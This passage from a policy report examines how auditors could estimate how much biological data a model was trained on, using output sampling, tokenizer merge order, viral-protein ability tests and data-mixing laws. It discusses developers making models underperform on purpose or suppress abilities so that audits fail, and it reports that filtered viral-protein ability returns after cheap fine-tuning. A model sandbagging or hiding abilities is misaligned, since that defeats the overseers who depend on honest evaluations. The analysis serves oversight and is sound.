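| OLMo-3 | Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Biomedical abstracts (PubMed) | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Descriptions of US health research grants | 0.35% | 7.5% |

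The classifier may have confused the three biomedical sections with each other, but that explains only part of the error. Together they made up 20.6 percent of the Pile, but the estimates add up to only 13.2 percent for this model and 10 percent for the smaller Pythia. However, these sections are English prose, and a string of amino acids should be much easier for a classifier to recognise than the difference between a journal article and a grant description.

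Luo and colleagues also trained three small GPT-2 models on different mixtures of the same seven categories. LLMSurgeon scored 88 percent on a mixture dominated by web text, where guessing equal shares for all categories would have scored 54 percent. On a balanced mixture it scored 76 percent, below the 83 percent for guessing equal shares. Its lowest score was 50 percent, on a mixture that was 70 percent books. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between books and other categories. If that's right, a corpus that was 70 percent DNA should be easier to estimate, but they tested no biological sequences.

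### A planted category

In the experiment closest to a regulator's question, Luo and colleagues added toxic text to GPT-2's training data. They trained the model on about 12 billion tokens from the same seven categories, but replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the tokens with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for testing whether models produce offensive language. They added "toxic" to the list as an eighth category and ran the method without adjusting it to each model.

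| Actual toxic share | Estimated toxic share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 12.0% | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 22.7% | 2.7 points |

The estimates ranked the three models correctly, but each was 2 to 3 points too high. Luo and colleagues report the first result as 97.1 percent accuracy, which is 100 minus the error. By that measure, an estimate of zero for the same model would have scored 95 percent. They report no results for a model trained without toxic text, so the results don't show what the method would estimate if a developer had excluded it. If the error were the same size, the method would estimate 2 to 3 percent toxic text when there was none.

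These conditions were also favourable. RealToxicityPrompts contains only about 100,000 short pieces of text, so the 600 million tokens of it used to train the 5 percent model presumably included many repetitions. A model may reproduce such repeated text more readily than text from a large database it was trained on only once.

An estimate with an error of 3 percentage points could distinguish a biological share of 40 percent from one of 60 percent. It would be useless for enforcing a limit on total biological compute, because a large model could reach that limit with 1 percent of its tokens or less. Repeating this experiment with DNA instead of toxic text, at shares of 0, 1, 45 and 55 percent, would be fairly cheap and would answer most of a regulator's questions about the method.

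### Prompts, categories and later training

The estimates depend heavily on how the auditor prompts the model. Luo and colleagues compared neutral prompts with five other styles. With expository prompts, the score for OLMo-1B fell from 94 to 23 percent, and prompts about coding had the same effect. For Amber, however, the score was 92 percent with expository prompts and 79 percent with neutral ones. Neutral prompts were the best choice overall, but an auditor who doesn't know the true mixture can't tell whether a given model is an exception. One precaution is to use several styles and distrust the estimate if the results differ widely.

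This problem could be worse for biological data, because a neutral prompt in English may lead the model to continue in English. Galactica, the science model described earlier, learned from protein sequences placed between special markers, so it might rarely write a protein unless the prompt included a marker. Starting without a prompt avoids this, but some DNA and protein models learn only to fill in hidden tokens and have no natural way to write a sequence from scratch.

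Counting each generated text once also gives something closer to a category's share of documents than its share of tokens, because a model given no prompt should choose a category about as often as texts of that category started in training. The two shares can be very different, as the earlier example of web pages and bacterial genomes showed. The size of the error would depend on how the developer split the genomes into pieces for training, which an auditor with only query access may not know.

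The auditor fixes the list of categories in advance, and the estimated shares must add up to 100 percent. If the auditor leaves out DNA, the software will assign its share of the training data to something else, perhaps code. Splitting a category too finely also makes the estimates worse. When Luo and colleagues treated two similar collections of web pages, Common Crawl and C4, as separate categories, the score for the smaller LLaMA-1 model fell from 95 to 42 percent. An auditor would therefore probably get better results from one broad category of biological sequences than from separate ones for, say, viruses and the bacteria they infect.

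Training a model in stages can make the mixture in its outputs differ from the mixture in its training data. For example, a large text model that is trained further on proteins may mostly write proteins, even if they make up 1 percent of all its training data. An estimate based on its outputs would then overstate the share of proteins in the data, though it might be a better guide to what the model can do than the true share would be.

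Luo and colleagues expect similar distortion from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, but they did not measure it. This training rewards answers that users find useful, which rarely include unrequested DNA sequences. A deceptive developer could go further and train the model not to write sequences at all, which should take far less effort than falsifying a corpus. The auditor should therefore ask for the version of the model from before this training, although a deceptive developer might alter that version too.

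### What the order of merges reveals

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes and counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most common pair into a new token, then updates the counts and repeats until it has as many tokens as the developer wants. The finished tokenizer stores the merges in the order they were made, because it has to apply them to new text in that order.

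Hayase, Liu and colleagues realised in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that this list records what was common in the sample. For example, the 52nd merge in the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break. That combination is rare in prose but ends many lines of computer code, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

Each merge gives a mathematical constraint. Suppose αᵢ is the share of category i in the sample, and cᵢ(p) is how often the pair p occurs in a fixed amount of text from that category after all the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged the pair m at this step, then

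Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p.

The auditor can count the pairs in text of the same kinds. For a simplified example, take a tokenizer built on English and DNA, with these counts per million bytes:

| Pair | In English | In DNA |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20,000 | 0 |
| i + n | 15,000 | 0 |
| A + T | 0 | 60,000 |

If b is the DNA share and the first merge is "th", then 20,000(1 − b) is at least 60,000b, so b is at most 25 percent. If the next merge is "AT", ahead of "in", then 60,000b is at least 15,000(1 − b), so b is at least 20 percent. These two merges show that the DNA share is between 20 and 25 percent, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges.

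Because the auditor's text is never identical to the developer's, some constraints will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow each constraint to be violated by some amount and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that minimise the total violation. There can be tens of billions of constraints, so their software starts with a few and adds others only when a trial solution violates them. The hardest cases took up to a day on ordinary processors.

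The resulting shares are in bytes, which would suit a rule that counts bytes in a fixed encoding.

### Accuracy on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on random mixtures with known proportions, using 10 gigabytes of data for each. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for mixtures of five categories, converted from the squared errors they report. The simpler methods estimated the mixture from how compactly the tokenizer encoded each category, or from how many of its tokens seemed to belong to each.

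| Mixture | Random guess | Better of two simpler methods | Order of merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| English text and code from different sources | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The method is most accurate when the categories differ in their most frequent letter pairs, as languages do, and least accurate when they share a vocabulary, as books and Wikipedia do. DNA and English have almost no frequent letter pairs in common, so the method might well give a precise estimate for a tokenizer trained on both, but Hayase and colleagues did not test biological data.

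The errors grow when the auditor's text is a poor match for the training data. For mixtures of ten languages built from web pages, the typical error was 0.015 points when the auditor also counted pairs in web pages, but 1.7 points when the auditor used Wikipedia. Leaving some languages out of the list also made the estimates worse, but they were still much better than guessing.

### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

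For commercial models, Hayase and colleagues estimated the shares of 111 languages, four kinds of English text, and code. The models are now old, but the results give an idea of what a tokenizer can reveal.

| Tokenizer | English web text | Books | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
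| Claude 1 and 2 | 12.7% | 17.4% | 57.5% | 3.7% |

Much of this agrees with what the developers had disclosed. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, and had presented GPT-4o as better at other languages. The 15 percent estimate for books in GPT-2 was surprising because OpenAI had collected the model's data from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had noticed some books among those pages, but the estimate suggests there were many more.

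Meta's first LLaMA model allows a stricter check, because Meta published the proportions of its training data. Books made up 4.5 percent and general web pages 82 percent. The tokenizer method gave 23.1 percent for books and 11.3 percent for English web text. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the one it used for the model. LLMSurgeon, which uses text the model generates, estimated 4.5 percent for books in the smaller LLaMA-1 model. Both estimates could be right, since the tokenizer method describes the tokenizer's training data and LLMSurgeon describes the model's.

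### Why tokenizers may reveal little about biological data

Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer. Meta's Llama 3 uses the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adds 27,744 of its own. OLMo and Pythia use a tokenizer built on the Pile for another model, GPT-NeoX. If a developer borrowed one of these and trained a model mostly on proteins, the list of merges would not reflect the protein data. An auditor can at least detect the borrowing by comparing the list with those of known tokenizers.

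Many biological models have tokenizers with no merges to examine. If every nucleotide or amino acid is its own token, the tokenizer is a list of letters, and it would be the same whether the model was trained on a billion sequences or a trillion. A tokenizer that cuts DNA into fixed groups of six doesn't depend on the training data either. Even when a model is trained on both text and biological sequences, the merges may not reflect the sequences. Galactica's developers, for example, gave each letter of a sequence its own token while using ordinary tokens for text.

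A developer would find it hard to disguise existing merges. Hayase and colleagues point out that reordering them would make the tokenizer split familiar words in unfamiliar ways and leave some tokens it could never produce. But a deceptive developer could build the tokenizer on English from the start. The model would then need more tokens for each DNA sequence, which would make training more expensive, but it could still learn from the DNA data.

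For these reasons, a tokenizer is better evidence of the presence of biological data than of its absence. If thousands of merges join runs of A, C, G and T, the developer had a lot of DNA sequence data when it built the tokenizer and probably meant to train on it. An auditor learns very little from finding no such merges. The merge list also can't show how many passes the developer later made over the data, or what it added in later stages of training. An auditor who finds DNA merges in a model declared as text-only should ask where the tokenizer came from and request the data used to build it.

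## Inferring biological training data from biological ability

A model that predicts proteins well has probably trained on proteins. An auditor with a copy of the weights could test the model on biological tasks and infer what it trained on. Unlike mixture estimation from outputs, this also works on models that fill in hidden letters in a sequence but can't write one from scratch. It works better for checking whether a developer left something out than for estimating the share of biological data.

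### Three measures of ability

The simplest measure is the loss on sequences outside the training data. For a protein model that fills in hidden letters, the auditor hides one amino acid at a time and notes the probability that the model gives to the real one:

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln p(real amino acid at position i, given all the others),

where n is the length of the protein. The unit is the nat. A model that guessed evenly among the twenty amino acids would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

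Predicting the effects of mutations is closer to useful work. Biologists make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one functions. The model's score for a mutation is

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid),

with that position hidden. The auditor ranks the mutations by score and compares this ranking with the laboratory's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, has 217 such experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins.

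The auditor can also fit a simple classifier to the model's internal values to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. The classifier's accuracy shows how much the model has learned about protein structure.

A score on any of these tests means little by itself, because larger models do better at almost everything. The auditor needs to compare it with the scores of reference models of the same size and design, some trained with the data in question and some without.

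### What happens when developers leave out viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment with such reference models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several other institutions trained 23 models with the ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each processed about 315 billion tokens from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group.

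Some models trained on all 49.5 million sequences. The others trained on what remained after one of four filters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11 percent of the sequences). The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8 percent). The table shows the effect of the filter that removed all viral proteins but kept those relatives (0.88 percent).

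| Weights | Rise in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The rise in loss was statistically significant at every model size, and the change in correlation was significant for the two largest models. Predictions of contacts within viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats. Leaving out less than 1 percent of the data therefore had a clear effect on the larger models, specific to viral proteins.

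The trace grows with model size because larger models learn more from their training data. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196. When viral proteins were removed from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For non-viral mutations, the increases were almost equal, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

But the trace was very uneven across viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 percent of the total rise in loss. They were also the only family for which predictions of mutation effects clearly got worse. In the model with 650 million weights, the loss on influenza A proteins rose by only 0.008 nats, so an auditor checking a developer's claim to have left out influenza would have seen almost no difference between models trained with and without it. Performance tended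 to fall most on the families that the unfiltered model predicted best, so the test is informative only for families that the model would have predicted well if trained on them.

Relatives of viral proteins also make it harder to infer training data from ability. Removing them along with the viral proteins raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by another 0.086 nats, a third of the total effect. A developer that honestly removed every protein labelled "viral" would therefore still have a model with some viral ability.

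Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and used only one design. They also stopped training at 150,000 steps, while Meta trained the original ESM-2 for 500,000. The gap in viral loss was still growing when they stopped, so fully trained models might show a stronger trace.

### Erasing the trace for about 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins they had removed. After at most 1.3 billion tokens, 0.4 percent of the original training, the models matched the unfiltered ones on average, both in loss on viral proteins and in predicting the effects of mutations. They still fell short on some individual mutation experiments, by up to 0.136 in correlation.

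Recovering the largest model's loss on viral sequences took the most compute, between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most of the relevant protein data is public.

An auditor can't tell from a good score on viral proteins whether the model learned them in its main training or in a few hours of fine-tuning. A poor score applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the weights are public, anyone with the sequences and the skill can fine-tune the model to score higher.

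In the models with 650 million weights, fine-tuning to recover the viral ability slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. An auditor could look for this increase, but only with a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and a developer could probably avoid it by mixing other proteins into the fine-tuning data.

When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. A moderately good score therefore doesn't prove that a developer broke a promise to exclude viral data.

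### Evo 2 and its missing viruses

The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model mentioned earlier, used its performance to check their own exclusion of some training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that they trained the 40-billion-weight model on 9.3 trillion tokens, one nucleotide per token, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants and animals) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

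Two results fit the declared exclusion. Evo 2 had high perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses also did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins. The good results matter because a model that was poor at all biology would have failed the viral tests too.

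Brixi and colleagues also published their training data, so anyone can look for the viruses directly. The performance tests mainly show that leaving the viruses out had the intended effect. If the training data were closed, the same results would be much weaker evidence that the viruses had been left out. Scale AI, which studied models such as Evo 2 with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers after data filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. A model can therefore have learned more than its poor answers suggest.

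Evo 2 also shows how a badly chosen test could mislead a regulator about the biological share of a model's training data. It was trained entirely on DNA, but if a regulator tested it only on human viruses, it would seem to have learned almost no biology.

### Why ability doesn't reveal the share

Models trained on the same proportion of biological data can differ greatly in biological ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, using only protein data. The models' ability to predict mutation effects varied enormously because some had nearly 400 times as many weights as others.

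High ability doesn't imply a high share of biological training data either. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026), an internal OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7 percent of its designs on MotifBench, a test of building proteins around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

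These were computer evaluations, and the laboratory results were more modest. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, compared with 19 percent in RFdiffusion's original paper. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), adds that the models were weak at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence and that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks.

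OpenAI does not appear to have published the biological share of GPT-6's training data, but biological data is very unlikely to be the majority for a model that also writes software and converses in many languages. Such a model can still be good at protein design, partly because a small share of a very large corpus can be a lot of biological data, as with the mixed models described earlier. According to oaoage, GPT-6 also draws on mathematics, physics and chemistry when it designs a protein. A model can learn these subjects from ordinary text.

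The order of training also matters. OpenAI built an earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, by further training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o on mostly protein data. Tests would show strong protein ability, but not how much ordinary text the model was trained on first.

### Inverting the laws of data mixing

Developers want to know how a model's loss will depend on its data mixture, so that they can choose a good one before an expensive run. A common formula is

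Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(Σ tᵢⱼ αⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on category i, αⱼ is the share of category j in the training data, and researchers find the other numbers by training models on known mixtures. *Aioli* (2024) reports that this formula accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation in loss, on average, across six data settings.

An auditor would want to run the formula backwards, from losses to shares. In the paper that sorted the texts written by MAP-NEO 7B, Liang and colleagues also derived the algebra for this:

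α = T⁻¹β, with βᵢ = ln((Lᵢ − cᵢ) ÷ kᵢ),

where T is the table of the numbers tᵢⱼ. They skipped this step in their experiment because nobody had the constants for real models. Their derivation also infers each loss from how often the model writes in that category. That looks doubtful, since loss depends on how predictable a kind of text is as well as how common it was in training. An auditor with the weights could avoid the problem by measuring the losses directly.

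Nobody seems to have tried this for biological data, so whether it would work is a matter of inference. Take a corpus of only English and protein, and suppose that reference models give a protein loss of 2.0 + 0.9 × exp(−5b), where b is the protein share. A model with a loss of 2.3 would then have a share of −ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 5, or 22 percent. The same invented formula gives these losses:

| Protein share | Protein loss (nats) |
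|---|---|
| 0% | 2.90 |
| 1% | 2.86 |
| 10% | 2.55 |
| 40% | 2.12 |
| 60% | 2.04 |

The curve is steep near zero and nearly flat around one half, where a rule about "primarily" biological data needs precision. The difference between 40 and 60 percent protein is only about 0.08 nats. Maiwald and colleagues found a difference of 0.076 nats between their own unfiltered model with 650 million weights and Meta's ESM-2 of the same size. Both had trained entirely on protein, but Meta's had trained more than three times as long and may also have trained on some of the test sequences. An auditor who didn't know how long a model had trained could mistake one with 60 percent protein for one with 40 percent.

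A model's loss on protein data may also depend on the other categories in its training mixture. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, analysed 512 small models trained on known mixtures of 17 kinds of text. Several kinds that seemed unhelpful by themselves lowered the loss when combined with others, especially web text. If protein data interacts with scientific papers in this way, different mixtures could produce the same protein loss.

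The constants would also have to fit the model under audit. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn that results from small stand-in models often transfer poorly when the design or training settings change. They describe attempts to work backwards to a model's training mixture as still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

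For a small protein model, an auditor could train reference models of the same size. At the chip prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, training one with 650 million weights on 315 billion tokens would cost about $4,000, so training ten with different shares of protein data would cost about $40,000. This experiment would be worthwhile, and would probably work best for shares of a few percent. For a model the size of GPT-6, each full-size reference model would cost as much as developing a new flagship model.

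### When a model hides what it can do

All of these tests assume the model performs as well as it can, but chatbots often don't, for innocent reasons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two biology tests, and scored higher on the questions they did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make such models look much less capable than they are. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biological questions, and an auditor should ask for the same.

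A deceptive developer could instead train a model to do badly on purpose. Measuring loss from the weights helps, because a refusal doesn't change the probabilities that the model gives to amino acids. The developer would have to damage the predictions themselves, which would make the model less useful for biology in general, though only slightly if the damage were limited to a few virus families. An auditor should be suspicious of a model that does worse on a category than a reference model that never trained on it. A loss well above 3.0 nats per amino acid, for example, is worse than guessing uniformly among the 20 amino acids.

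Developers can also remove knowledge after training, often for good safety reasons. One method, called unlearning, trains the model further to suppress its knowledge of a subject. Another confines that knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. In both cases the model has trained on the data but performs on tests as if it had not, so a low score would seem to support a developer's false claim that it had excluded the data.

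To check whether biological data was excluded from training, an auditor could briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on that data. If the model gained biological ability very quickly, that would suggest it had learned the subject before. Maiwald and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored abilities suppressed after training. Undoing data filtering takes far more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) filtered text about biological risks out of the training data of general language models. Restoring the lost ability in a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 10,000 steps. The test wouldn't work for small protein models, because the smallest filtered ones in the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues had already recovered at the first check, after 500 steps.

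### Should regulators classify by ability instead?

If a regulator can learn so little about the corpus from tests of ability, it might reasonably classify models by what they can do instead of what they were trained on, since the harm comes from the ability. A rule based on ability would cover GPT-6 if it proved dangerous in biology, as well as the large mixed models that the 2023 clause missed, and it wouldn't require anyone to define a biological token. Developers already classify some models this way. OpenAI, for example, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

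Biological ability is also hard to measure. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet links the two for protein models. A regulator could set a threshold for the correlation on viral mutations, but would have little basis for choosing the number. The result would also depend on the testers' effort, and developers would have a reason to make their models look weak.

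An advantage of regulating training data rather than ability is that a developer knows its planned mixture before training starts, so it can tell whether the rule will apply and keep the right records. It can't be sure of a model's abilities until the model exists. The mixture of a completed run also stays fixed, while measured ability can rise whenever somebody finds a better way to prompt or fine-tune the model.

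Training data still has a large influence on ability, at least in specialised models. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the data, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models were not simply inferring the missing viruses from the others. The researchers see this result as encouraging for controls on access to dangerous data. The link is weaker in general-purpose models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33 percent, so much of the ability remained.

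A regulator could use data and compute to decide which developers must submit a model for testing, then use the test results to decide what safeguards the model needs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's proposal to evaluate models "trained primarily on biological data" already includes the first step. With both steps, an error in the biological share of the training data would lead to an unnecessary or missed test, but wouldn't by itself decide the model's legal status. The data condition would still miss a model like GPT-6, so general-purpose models would need a separate testing requirement based on compute.
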